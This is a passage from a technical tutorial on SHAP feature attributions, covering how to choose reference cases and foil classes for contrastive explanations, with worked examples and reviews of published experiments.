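where $x'$ is a random counterfactual and sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If the counterfactuals have a higher income on average than the applicant, the arrow for income points up. The arrow is less reliable when counterfactuals lie on both sides of the case, because their average may then fall close to it or on the less useful side.

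The test used two sets of loan data and one set of wine ratings. For each rejected case, up to 4,000 per dataset, the researchers took the 100 nearest training cases with the other prediction as counterfactuals. They then simulated a user who reads the explanation and changes the top few features that count against them, in the direction of the arrows, until the decision flips. They measured how far the features had to move, in percentiles of the training data. Counterfactual SHAP led to the smaller change more often than SHAP with the training set, cases with another label or cases with another prediction as the reference. This held on all three datasets, and the advantage tended to grow as the user changed more features.

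These results are encouraging for people who want to reverse a decision, but they don't isolate the effect of the background. Ordinary SHAP has no arrows, so the researchers gave it one fixed set for the whole dataset, based on the correlation between each feature and the outcome, while Counterfactual SHAP had arrows fitted to each case. Some, perhaps much, of its advantage may come from better arrows. No real applicants took part, either.

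The counterfactuals in that test were real cases, but software can also generate them, which lets the user choose the base value. The method of Geada and colleagues starts from the training cases whose outputs are closest to a chosen number, perturbs them slightly, and searches for nearby inputs that produce almost exactly that number. They tried it on a model of California house prices, with the lowest price in the data as the target. Nearly all the attributions were positive, so they could be read as additions to that lowest price. Using random samples, cluster centers or the full training set of 16,512 cases as the reference cases gave explanations very similar to one another.

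A chosen base value is easier to explain to a customer than an average, but the references may be inputs that never occur. A search that looks only for the right output can combine a remote location with a city's density, which makes "compared with the cheapest housing" not quite true. Hentschel makes this objection to generated backgrounds in general, because realistic ones require an accurate model of how all the features vary together, which is hard to build when there are many features.

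### Cases near a neutral prediction

In a July 2026 working paper, Hentschel proposes a background of real cases for which the model's prediction is neutral. By default, neutral means the average prediction. For a model with one output, the procedure orders the training cases by prediction and takes a fixed number closest to the average. It then shifts this window up or down until the mean prediction within it is as close to the average as possible.

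Using neutral cases instead of the full dataset can change the attributions even though the base value is the average prediction either way, because the base value fixes only their sum. For the earlier function $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, the output at (0, 0) is 1 and the average output is 2, so the two attributions must sum to −1. With the full dataset as the reference, $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets zero, because $x_2$ is at its mean. Among the neutral cases, $x_2$ averages about 0.56, because a case with a typical $x_1$ needs a fairly high $x_2$ to reach an output of 2. Relative to those cases, $x_2$ therefore gets −0.56 and $x_1$ gets −0.44.

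Hentschel defends the second answer on the grounds that every neutral reference has roughly the prediction that the user wants to compare with, whereas the full dataset only has that prediction on average. This is a fair point, but many users would find it odd that an ordinary value of $x_2$ gets more than half of the blame. They would need to know that the comparison is with cases that score 2, and that such cases are not ordinary in every feature.

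The paper also compares backgrounds on a neural network that classifies small images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The explanations cover all ten class scores at once, as centered logits. To measure the effect of random sampling, Hentschel drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 training images each and held everything else fixed. The resulting attributions differed from one another by about 10% of their typical size. Any two explanations shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels, and the average rank correlation was 0.96. Backgrounds generated from a fitted statistical model and filtered for neutrality varied by about 7%.

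The neutral background has no such variation, because the same data and model always produce the same 100 images. This stability is convenient but doesn't show that the explanation is good, since the all-black image is just as stable, and so is a random sample that the analyst saves and reuses. A better argument for the method is that its average prediction was closer to neutral than that of any other background in the comparison. Its distance from neutral was 0.16, compared with 0.27 for a random sample, 0.83 for the mean image and 2.13 for the all-black image.

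Using real cases near neutrality as references has two main limits, both of which Hentschel acknowledges. First, SHAP's composites can be unrealistic even if every reference is real. Second, there may be few cases near neutrality. An accurate digit classifier is rarely undecided among ten digits, so the images nearest to neutral may be strange. When the data are sparse, the window has to widen, and Hentschel advises reporting the remaining distance from neutral instead of treating it as zero.

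For contrastive questions, the most useful references may be cases that are neutral between the two classes, an option the paper mentions but does not test on data. These cases have a margin near zero, so the attributions add up to the whole margin. In the agent-run example, the margin of tool error over state loss is $2e - 2c$, so the tied runs are those with both problems or neither. If half of the tied runs have both, the tool error and the missing overflow each get an attribution of 1. If only a fifth do, they get 1.6 and 0.4. The total is 2 either way, but the split depends on which tied runs happen to be in the data.

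### Independent or conditional drawing

After choosing the references, the user still has to decide whether to draw the absent features independently or conditionally. Conditional drawing can credit a feature that the model does not use, as it did with lifting in the model that hires every man.

This is an even bigger drawback for contrastive explanations, because conditional drawing has no fixed comparison group. The references are all men when a man's sex is known, but all good lifters when his lifting ability is known. Merrick and Taly show that the result can't be written as an average over single references, so we can't name one set of cases as the comparison. The attributions can also differ greatly from the model's weights. In a linear example from Herren and colleagues with strongly correlated features, conditional drawing turns weights of −2, 1.5 and 0.5 into −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41.

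Independent drawing has the opposite fault because it tests the model on impossible cases. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a loan model whose inputs include age and life stage, although age determines life stage. For a rejected applicant aged 35, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, with a value of 0.23, but some of its composites were 35-year-olds in the "older" stage. When the researchers allowed only consistent combinations, life stage got a value of zero and age ranked first.

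They also built a model that depends only on age for every possible applicant but behaves erratically on impossible ones. Independent drawing produced an impossible combination in 31.8% of coalitions. Conditional drawing still did so in 4.8%, because its estimate of the conditional distribution is sometimes wrong. As the erratic part grew, Kernel SHAP gave life stage the larger attribution more and more often. Because this model was designed to behave erratically, the result doesn't show how often real models do. But coalitions that could trigger such behavior are common. Across nine datasets, Lee and colleagues found that between 64% and 74% of coalitions, on average, broke at least one constraint that their software had identified.

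For "why P rather than Q?" questions, independent drawing is usually better because it keeps the comparison group fixed. The user can avoid the worst composites by treating features that determine one another, such as age and life stage, as a single feature. Matching also helps. If a 35-year-old's references are all middle-aged, no composite will combine an age with the wrong life stage.

### Choosing a background to mislead

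If the choice of background can change the answer, someone with a stake in the result can pick a background that favors them. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, by Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), addresses this risk. The moving company's data show how this can happen.

The crudest trick is to leave women out of the background. If the model hires every man and ignores lifting, sex gets an attribution of 1 minus the share of men in the background. With 90% men it gets 0.10, and with only men it gets zero. An auditor could catch this from the base value, which rises from 0.9 to 1 and leaves nothing to explain. But if the model hires only men who lift well, the 10% of women in the background can be replaced with men who lift badly. The base value then stays at 0.5, while the attribution of sex drops from 0.05 to zero and that of lifting rises to 0.5. The attributions still satisfy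 the sum rule, so an auditor would have to look at the reference cases themselves to notice that the women are missing.

Even checking each feature separately may not be enough. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart-disease dataset while keeping each variable's distribution nearly the same. They then plotted how a model's average prediction changed with one of the variables. The curve rose clearly with the original data, but the trend disappeared with the altered data. They demonstrated this for these curves, not for SHAP values, but both depend on how the features occur together in the reference data.

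One reply is that no background is neutral, so choosing a reference is a legitimate way to choose a question, as long as the user declares it. Merrick and Taly go further and say that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. The reply works for honest choices. "Compared with other male applicants, his sex made no difference" is true and not misleading, because it states the comparison. But the reply doesn't cover a company that falsely claims to have used a random sample, and it helps little when a company openly declares its reference but picks the most flattering of several defensible ones. For audits, Woźnica and colleagues therefore recommend that the auditor specify the data, with the training set as a good default, and check whether the results hold on other data.

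### Picking and reporting a background

A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Write down the question, including the foil, before computing anything. "Why was this application rejected?" is too vague. "Why did it score 0.28, when accepted applications average 0.05?" is specific enough.
2. Turn the foil into a rule that another person could apply to the same data. The rule should specify whether the outcome is an event or a prediction, which features have to match, and what period the cases come from.
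3. Count the cases that satisfy the rule and read a few of them. If there are too few, relax the matching before resorting to generated cases.
4. Compute the group's average output. If it is close to the output of the case, the attributions have little or nothing to add up to, and the group is probably too similar to the case or the wrong one.
5. Use the whole group if the model is fast enough. Otherwise draw a random sample, save it, and enlarge it until the confidence intervals are narrow compared with the differences that matter.
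6. Look at the attributions against single references as well as their average. If an important feature has large values of both signs, split the group and report the parts separately.
7. Repeat the calculation with one other background that a reasonable critic might have chosen. If the top feature changes, report both results.

The report should then give the rule, the number of references, their average output, how absent features got their values, and the confidence intervals. It should also make the reference cases available to whoever has to check the explanation, or at least to an auditor if the cases contain private data.

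## Choosing which class or pair of classes to explain

The comparison depends on both the reference cases and the output being explained. Many people explain the score of the predicted class, but in a classifier with three or more classes, that score has a flaw that no choice of reference cases can fix.

### What is wrong with a single class score

Adding the same term to every logit changes no prediction, but it can change the attribution of any single logit. In the agent-run classifier, for example, subtracting run length from all three logits reduced that feature's attribution to zero. The change can be arbitrarily large. Adding $\delta$ times run length to every logit shifts the feature's attribution by $2\delta$ for every class, so a $\delta$ of 4 would raise its attribution for tool error from 2 to 10.

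Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use this argument against explaining one class at a time. The same freedom exists in neural networks. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss. A weighted sum of logits is unaffected if its weights add up to zero, because any term shared by all the logits cancels. The margin, with weights of 1 and −1, is the simplest example.

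The objection that nobody adds such terms to a real model has some merit. Under the usual training loss, each step pushes some logits up and others down by amounts that cancel, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weights over the classes. Networks normally start with small random weights, so the part that all the logits share is arbitrary but often small.

In practice, the bigger problem is that similar classes share features. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 73% for northern fulmar and 22% for black-footed albatross. They made heat maps with GradCAM, which takes the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected, weights each by its effect on a class score, and adds them up. The maps for both species covered the bird. Blurring the areas that count against a class should raise its probability,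 but blurring those areas for the albatross lowered its probability to below 5%. When they used a contrastive version of GradCAM to choose the areas, the probability rose to 84%.

### When one class is enough

A single score is still the right target for some models and some questions. A model that predicts a house price has only one output. A yes-or-no model with one logit is already contrastive. Wang and Wang prove that if such a model has two logits instead, the difference between them, called the margin, serves the same function as the single logit, so the analyst should explain the margin.

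Other models make several yes-or-no predictions at once. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, trained a network to predict whether a DNA sequence contained one short pattern, whether it contained another, and whether it contained both. A high score for one pattern does not lower the score for the other, so each score can be explained on its own.

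A single class score also suits someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph raise the model's dog score. The answer should include features that dogs share with wolves, but explaining the difference between the dog and wolf scores would remove them.

### Mean, maximum and weighted contrasts

A user who doesn't have a particular foil in mind can still bring in the other classes. Wang and Wang compare three ways to do so. Let $\phi_i^t$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for the target class $t$, and let there be $C$ classes. The mean contrast subtracts the average attribution of the other classes:

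$$\phi_i^t - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s\neq t}\phi_i^s$$

The maximum contrast subtracts only the attribution of the strongest rival, $s^*$, which is the class with the highest logit apart from $t$:

$$\phi_i^t - \phi_i^{s^*}$$

The weighted contrast, which is Wang and Wang's own proposal, subtracts all the rivals in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}}$$

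The weights $\alpha_s$ are what softmax would give if the target class did not exist. For the agent run, state loss has a logit of 3 and success a logit of 0, so their weights are 95.3% and 4.7%. Against all runs, the attributions are:

| | Run length | Tool-error flag | Overflow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-error logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| State-loss logit | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Success logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
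| Mean contrast | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximum contrast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.09 | 1 | 0.95 |

The mean contrast gives run length as much credit as the tool error. Run length separates a failure from a success, and the mean contrast weights success as heavily as state loss, even though the model gave success a very low probability. This problem gets worse with more classes. In a classifier of 200 bird species, the one species that looks like the target has a weight of 1/199. Wang and Wang found that heat maps of the mean contrast looked almost the same as ordinary GradCAM maps.

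The maximum contrast is the margin over the runner-up, so it fits a "why P rather than Q?" question in which Q is the model's second choice. But it leaves out every other class, and the maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the bird's head supported both the first choice, a groove-billed ani, and the third, a shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more strongly, but the maximum contrast did not.

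The weighted contrast is close to the maximum contrast when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, as in the agent run, and equals the mean contrast when all rivals are equally likely. Its foil is a mix of the rivals, weighted using the logits of the run being explained, so attributions from different runs are relative to slightly different foils. A fixed pair of classes is therefore better for averaging attributions over many runs.

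### Logits or probabilities

The weighted contrast has a simple connection to the class probability. Differentiating softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -p_t\,p_s \quad (s \neq t)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the input is

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}p_t\,p_s\,\nabla z_s = p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\,\nabla z_s\Bigr)$$

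The fraction $p_s/(1-p_t)$ is the probability of class $s$ among the classes other than $t$, which is $\alpha_s$. The large bracket is therefore the weighted contrast of the gradients, and the gradient of the probability is that contrast multiplied by $p_t(1-p_t)$. To compute this contrast, a user of GradCAM or a similar gradient method only has to start from the probability instead of the logit, without computing a map for every class.

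The shortcut doesn't carry over exactly to SHAP. A gradient describes the model at a single point, where $p_t$ and the weights $\alpha_s$ have fixed values. SHAP also runs the model on composites, and there they have other values. To see how much this matters, compare the agent run with a single reference, a 10-step run with no tool error and no overflow:

| Length | Tool error | Probability of the tool-error class |
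|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | No | 42.2% |
| 30 steps | No | 48.8% |
| 10 steps | Yes | 84.4% |
| 30 steps | Yes | 87.6% |

Averaging over the two orders of entry gives SHAP values of 0.049 for run length and 0.405 for the tool error. Against the same reference, the weighted contrast of the logit attributions is 0.095 for run length and 2 for the tool error. Multiplying these by $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.109 for this run, gives 0.010 and 0.218. The two products add up to only half of the change in probability, and the SHAP value for run length is almost five times its product. In the 10-step composites, success has a weight of 27% among the rivals, compared with 5% in the run itself, so length has a larger effect there.

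The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ also shrinks the gradient as $p_t$ approaches 1. It is 0.25 when the model gives the class a probability of 50%, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. Within one image, it scales every value equally, so the pattern of the heat map doesn't change. But across images, features would seem to matter less when the model is more certain. If the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero.

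Shapley values of probabilities have a similar problem. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a binary classifier whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, with a reference of zero for both features. If $x_1$ is 50 and $x_2$ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25. The credit for $x_1$ halves even though its value has doubled, because the probability cannot exceed 1 and the two features now share the same increase. They recommend explaining the logit for this reason.

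It is possible to keep the contrast and avoid the shrinkage by explaining the log-odds of the class against all the others together:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{s\neq t}e^{z_s}$$

The gradient of this expression is the weighted contrast without the extra factor. SHAP can divide the expression among the features, as it can any other output. Probabilities are still better when a reader needs to know how many percentage points each feature contributed, for instance because a decision depends on a probability threshold.

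No single scale has worked best for every method in experiments. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that GradCAM-family methods did better on probabilities, methods that add up gradients along a path did better on logits, and plain gradient methods varied a lot. Many publications don't make clear whether they explain logits or probabilities, so their results are hard to compare.

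### Does the weighted contrast work?

Wang and Wang tested their method on nine image networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They changed every pixel slightly in the direction that each explanation indicated for the target class. The weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than the other explanations did. Ordinary logit gradients raised the target class's logit but did not reliably raise its probability, because the logits of other classes could rise too.

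Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and also found that the maximum contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, while the mean contrast behaved like the ordinary gradient. They first had to correct an equation in the original paper and learn from Wang and Wang that the limit on pixel changes had been three times the published limit.

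Another experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and kept only those in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two species, the researchers used a heat map to divide the photograph into parts that supported the species and parts that counted against it. They kept one set of parts, blurred the other, and ran the network again. Their measure was the relative probability, which is a species' share of the probability that the top two have between them. For the second species, GradCAM gave these averages:

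| | Whole photograph | Supporting parts kept, ordinary | Supporting parts kept, weighted | Opposing parts kept, ordinary | Opposing parts kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The ordinary maps did surprisingly badly. Keeping the parts that supposedly opposed the second species raised its share almost as much as keeping the parts that supported it, and slightly more in Wang and Wang's version. Perhaps the blurring mainly made the two species harder for the network to distinguish, which would push the share toward one half whichever parts were kept. The weighted maps separated the two sets of parts clearly. Wang and Wang found the same advantage with aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Keeping the supporting parts raised the second class's share to between 0.54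 and 0.67 with ordinary GradCAM and to between 0.80 and 0.89 with the weighted version.

The heat maps did not reproduce. Wang and Wang wrote that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but Eriksson and colleagues found the reverse in every image they selected. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe the process in enough detail to check. They also tried the method on a vision transformer, a type of network that mixes information from all parts of an image in every layer. GradCAM mostly produced nonsense on this network, with or without the contrast. A method designed for such networks gave sensible maps, and its contrastive version also worked.

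Eriksson and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the experiments. The tests score an explanation by its effect on the probability, and the weighted contrast follows the gradient of the probability, so it was almost certain to score at least as well as the gradient of the logit. This seems right. The results do show that the two kinds of map differ greatly and that ordinary maps separate similar classes poorly, but they don't show that weighting is the best form of contrast. The blurring test left out the maximum contrast, which would probably have done about as well with two dominant classes.

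The advantage also depends on having a serious rival. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on photographs in which the second species had a probability below 10%. Keeping the parts that supported the top species left its relative probability at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. If no rival stands out, the rivals' maps tend to cancel each other, and the weighted contrast reduces to the ordinary explanation. This is a weakness when a model is confident and wrong, which is when people most want an explanation, because the user then has to name the foil.

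### Contrasts inside the network

Researchers can also use a named pair of classes to study what happens inside a network. The last layer of most classifiers is linear. It takes the hidden state $h$, which is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input, and multiplies it by a set of weights $w_k$ for each class. Leaving aside constant terms, the margin of the fact P over the foil Q is

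$$z_P - z_Q = (w_P - w_Q)^{\top}h = u^{\top}h$$

The hidden state may contain a thousand numbers, but only its component in the direction $u$ affects the choice between P and Q. Every direction at right angles to $u$ raises or lowers both logits equally. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, therefore project the hidden state onto $u$ and discard the rest:

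$$h_{P,Q} = \frac{u\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,h$$

To find out which inputs feed this component, they hide some words, or erase a concept such as gender from the hidden state, and measure how much the relative probability of the fact falls:

$$\frac{p_P}{p_P + p_Q} - \frac{q_P}{q_P + q_Q}$$

where $p$ stands for the probabilities before the change and $q$ for those after it. The relative probability depends only on the margin, and the projection leaves the margin as it was. Anyone who just wants this number can compute it from the two logits and skip the projection, which is useful mainly for studying the hidden state itself.

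The measure shows how much the importance of a feature depends on the foil. One of the models decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models are known to rely on word overlap between the sentences. When the model had predicted "follows", erasing the overlap concept reduced the relative probability of that answer by 0.433 with "neither" as the foil, but by only 0.006 with "contradicts" as the foil. The labels in the data may explain the difference. Among development examples with full overlap, 64% were labeled "follows", 30% "contradicts" and 7% "neither", so overlap is stronger evidence against "neither" than against "contradicts". The erasing procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, so a drop near zero doesn't prove that the model never used the concept.

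A direction in a hidden state means nothing to most readers. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, split the margin among concepts instead, which are visual patterns that software extracts from a network. They take the activations of a late layer for many images of one class and approximate them as sums of ten recurring patterns. For a new image, they estimate the amount $u_i$ of each pattern $i$. The importance of that pattern for the margin $M$ is then

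$$I_i = (u_i - u'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial M\bigl(u' + a(u-u')\bigr)}{\partial u_i}\,da$$

This is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $u'$ to the actual input. If the logits are linear in the patterns, the gradient is constant, and the formula reduces to the distance from the baseline times the difference between the two classes' weights. That is the linear SHAP formula for a margin, with the baseline in place of the background mean.

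Naming both classes therefore doesn't remove the need for a reference. Visser and colleagues use the zero vector, which stands for an image with none of the ten patterns. Suppose every beagle and every foxhound shows a certain pattern, and the model gives it slightly more weight for beagles. The pattern gets a positive value when the reference is the zero vector, but a value of zero when the reference is a group of foxhounds that show it equally strongly. Both values explain the margin of beagle over foxhound, but the first measures the effect of the pattern being present rather than absent.

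The network in the study often confuses beagles and English foxhounds. Ordinary concept importance ranked pattern 9 as important for recognizing beagles, but the pattern contributed much less to the margin over foxhounds. Pattern 2 came from photographs of beagles, but its value was strongly negative, so it favored the foxhound.

Visser and colleagues also split each value $I_i$ into two parts that add up to it, the pattern's effect on the beagle logit and its effect on the foxhound logit with the sign reversed. Several patterns strongly moved both logits in the same direction, so the two parts partly canceled. This suggests that these patterns represent features of hounds or dogs in general. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more patterns raised the beagle logit without much effect on the ridgeback logit. A value near zero can thus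 mean that a pattern affects neither class or that it strongly affects both, and only the separate parts show which.

The researchers then tested 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked patterns and measuring the change in the margin. Removing patterns ranked by contrastive importance moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing random patterns or those ranked by ordinary importance. The advantage over ordinary importance was greater when the aim was to find patterns that favored the foil, because the ordinary ranking has no negative values and cannot identify them. As in the bird experiments, the test measures the same quantity that the contrastive method explains.

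Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the values, because ten patterns only approximate the original activations. But the order and signs of the values remained valid when they removed the patterns directly from the activations. The patterns also come only from images of the target class, so something that appears in foxhounds but never in beagles may have no pattern to represent it.

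### Explaining all the classes at once

Centered logits, which have their average over the classes subtracted, are a good basis for explanations when some users would rather see the whole output than pick a pair of classes. Centering is older than SHAP. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) adjusts the weights so that a feature with the same weight for every class gets a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues also center the finished attributions by subtracting each feature's average over the classes.

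For the agent run against all runs, the centered attributions are:

| | Run length | Tool-error flag | Overflow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| State loss | 2/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Success | −4/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Centered logits sum to zero across classes, so each feature's attributions do too. A feature that supports one class must therefore count against at least one other, and the table shows which. Here, run length counts against success and equally in favor of both failures. The margin attribution for any pair of classes is still one class's row minus the other's.

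Checking that the totals are zero is also an easy way to test the software. Kernel SHAP's default sparse regression, controlled by the setting `l1_reg`, treats each class separately. If it dropped the overflow flag for tool error but kept it for the other classes, the last column would add up to −1/3. Hentschel reports that turning off the sparsity penalty restores the exact totals.

A single row of the table is harder to interpret because it is a rescaled mean contrast, so it depends on how the developer has divided up the classes. Multiplying the first row by 3/2, or by $C/(C-1)$ in general, gives the (1, 1, 0.5) from before. If the developer splits success into two classes, each with a logit of zero, run length's centered value for tool error rises from 2/3 to 1, although nothing about tool errors has changed. Its value in the margin of tool error over state loss stays at zero.

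*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) also explains all classes together, but starts from the probabilities. It uses a geometry based on logarithms of probability ratios, in which the features' contributions add up to the path from the base distribution to the prediction. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the margin between their logits, so here too a term shared by all the logits has no effect on the explanation.

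### Choosing the foil

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists methods whose foil is all the other classes, any other class, the second most likely class, a class that the user picks, or the prediction of a smaller model.

Most possible foils are useless because a foil adds information only if it shares most of the fact's features. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) took a photograph that a network had labeled a bull mastiff and made heat maps showing why it had not chosen each of the other 999 classes. The maps for golf ball, minibus and most other classes highlighted the dog's face, while the map for boxer highlighted the snout.

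If the prediction was wrong, the foil should be the true class. For example, if a run lost its state but the model predicted tool error, the right question is "Why did the model predict tool error rather than state loss?", even if the model ranked success second. Jacovi and colleagues use the correct label as the foil when they look for the words that led a language classifier to make mistakes. The label itself may be wrong, so the case should be read before the model is blamed. In one of their examples, the model's answer looked more defensible than the official one.

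If someone is surprised by a prediction, the foil should be the class they expected, even if the model gave it a low probability. A doctor who expected pneumonia learns little from a contrast between the two top-ranked classes if pneumonia ranked fifth. The two classes don't need to have similar scores. Shrikumar and colleagues worked with a digit classifier that was 99.2% accurate and looked for the pixels that made an image an 8 rather than a 3 or a 6. They subtracted one class's attributions from the other's, erased up to a fifth of the image in order of the difference, and measured the change in the log-odds of the two digits. The same procedure could target either foil, and it showed clear differences between attribution methods.

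The runner-up class is a sensible default foil when the user has no expectation and the prediction was right or can't yet be checked. It is the class the model came closest to choosing instead, so explaining the margin over it shows what decided the prediction. But the runner-up can be a poor foil if a photograph contains several objects. For a photograph of a cello and a guitar, one network ranked cello first and acoustic guitar second, while violin, the class that competed with cello for the same object, came fourth.

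Xie and colleagues find such competitors by running the classifier on its training images, listing the top classes for each image, and grouping classes that often appear in the same list. This grouping catches confusions that dictionary definitions would not reveal, such as between screwdrivers and syringes. Their explanations first contrast the groups and then the classes within each group.

Participants in the study also saw pairs of heat maps and were asked which map belonged to which of two easily confused labels. Among 60 postgraduates who had studied machine learning, those given separate maps for each class matched 45% correctly, no better than guessing, while those given the grouped contrasts matched 83%. Among 60 first-year students, the figures were 40% and 75%. People evidently can't tell from ordinary maps what distinguishes two similar classes. The study didn't compare the grouped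 contrasts with simply using the runner-up class as the foil, so it provides less evidence about how to choose the foil.

When two foils seem equally reasonable, the analyst should report both, because an average over foils can hide important differences between them. Jacovi and colleagues studied a classifier that reads short biographies and assigns one of 27 professions. About 90% of the paralegals in the data are women. When the researchers hid names and pronouns in biographies that the model had labeled "paralegal", the relative probability of that label fell by 10.5 percentage points with attorney as the foil, 1.2 points with accountant and 0.02 points with composer. An auditor who used only composer as the foil would conclude that the model ignores names and pronouns. An audit should therefore fix its foils in advance and include the classes that most resemble the fact but differ from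 it in the attribute under suspicion.

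## Reading the values for a single case

After the analyst has settled the output, the foil and the reference cases, SHAP returns one number per feature. A bare number is easy to misread, so the analyst should turn it into a sentence of this form:

> Compared with [the reference cases], [the feature's value] raises or lowers [the explained output] by [amount and unit], averaged over all orders of adding the features.

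For the length of the 30-step agent run, three of the values computed so far become:

| Output | Reference | Value | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-error logit | All runs | 2 | Compared with all runs, a length of 30 steps raises the tool-error logit by 2 points. |
| Margin of tool error over state loss | All runs | 0 | Compared with all runs, a length of 30 steps leaves the margin where it was. |
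| Probability of tool error | One clean 10-step run | 0.049 | Compared with that run, a length of 30 steps raises the probability of tool error by 4.9 percentage points, averaged over all orders. |

The first two sentences can leave out the averaging over orders, because in a linear model a feature contributes the same amount in every order. Each point a feature adds to the margin multiplies the odds of tool error against state loss by $e$, about 2.7. A point added to the tool-error logit can't be converted to odds this way, because the same feature may also change the other logits.

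People who use SHAP professionally often skip this step. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### The effect of changing a feature

A feature's value is not necessarily the amount by which the output would fall without that feature, although this is the most tempting way to misread it. For example, suppose two models each take two yes-or-no features, A and B. One model outputs 1 if both features are 1, and the other outputs 1 if at least one of them is. We explain each model's output for the input (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the reference.

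| Model | Output | Value of A | Value of B | Output if only A returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the "and" model, the feature that enters last adds the full point, while in the "or" model the feature that enters first does. Each feature enters first half the time and last half the time, so the SHAP values are the same in both models. But removing A reduces the "and" model's output to zero and leaves the "or" model's output unchanged.

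Returning one feature to its reference value removes the contribution that the feature makes when it enters last. That contribution has a weight of one half in the SHAP value when there are two features, and one tenth when there are ten. It equals the SHAP value when features don't interact. For example, run length gets 2 points in the tool-error logit, and shortening the run to the average of 10 steps would lower that logit by exactly 2.

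Kumar and colleagues discuss an example that mixes "and" with "or". A species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. If a beetle at that temperature has both mutations, people tend to explain its wings by the temperature, because the wings would not have grown without it but would have grown with only one of the mutations. Compared with a beetle that has none of the three, the Shapley formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Kumar and colleagues object to dividing the credit at all. The ranking matches what people would say here, but a reader can't tell from the value 1/6 that removing one mutation would make no difference.

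A value also does not show which way to move a feature to raise the output. In another of their examples, a model computes $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ from a single feature that follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's SHAP value is +2. This is the highest output the model can give, so any change in $x$ would lower it. Yet this person, seeing an above-average $x$ and a large positive value, might well conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further.

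The way to find the effect of a change is to make it and run the model again. This takes one run per change, which is much less computation than SHAP needs.

### When two features carry the same information

A small value doesn't prove that a prediction has little to do with a feature, because another feature may have taken the credit. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, that A and B are independent coin flips, and that a third feature, C, always equals B. For a case in which all three are 1, the values are:

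| Features in the explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, either way of drawing | 0.375 | 0.375 | |
| A, B and C, conditional drawing | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A, B and C, independent drawing, model reads B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| A, B and C, independent drawing, model reads C | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

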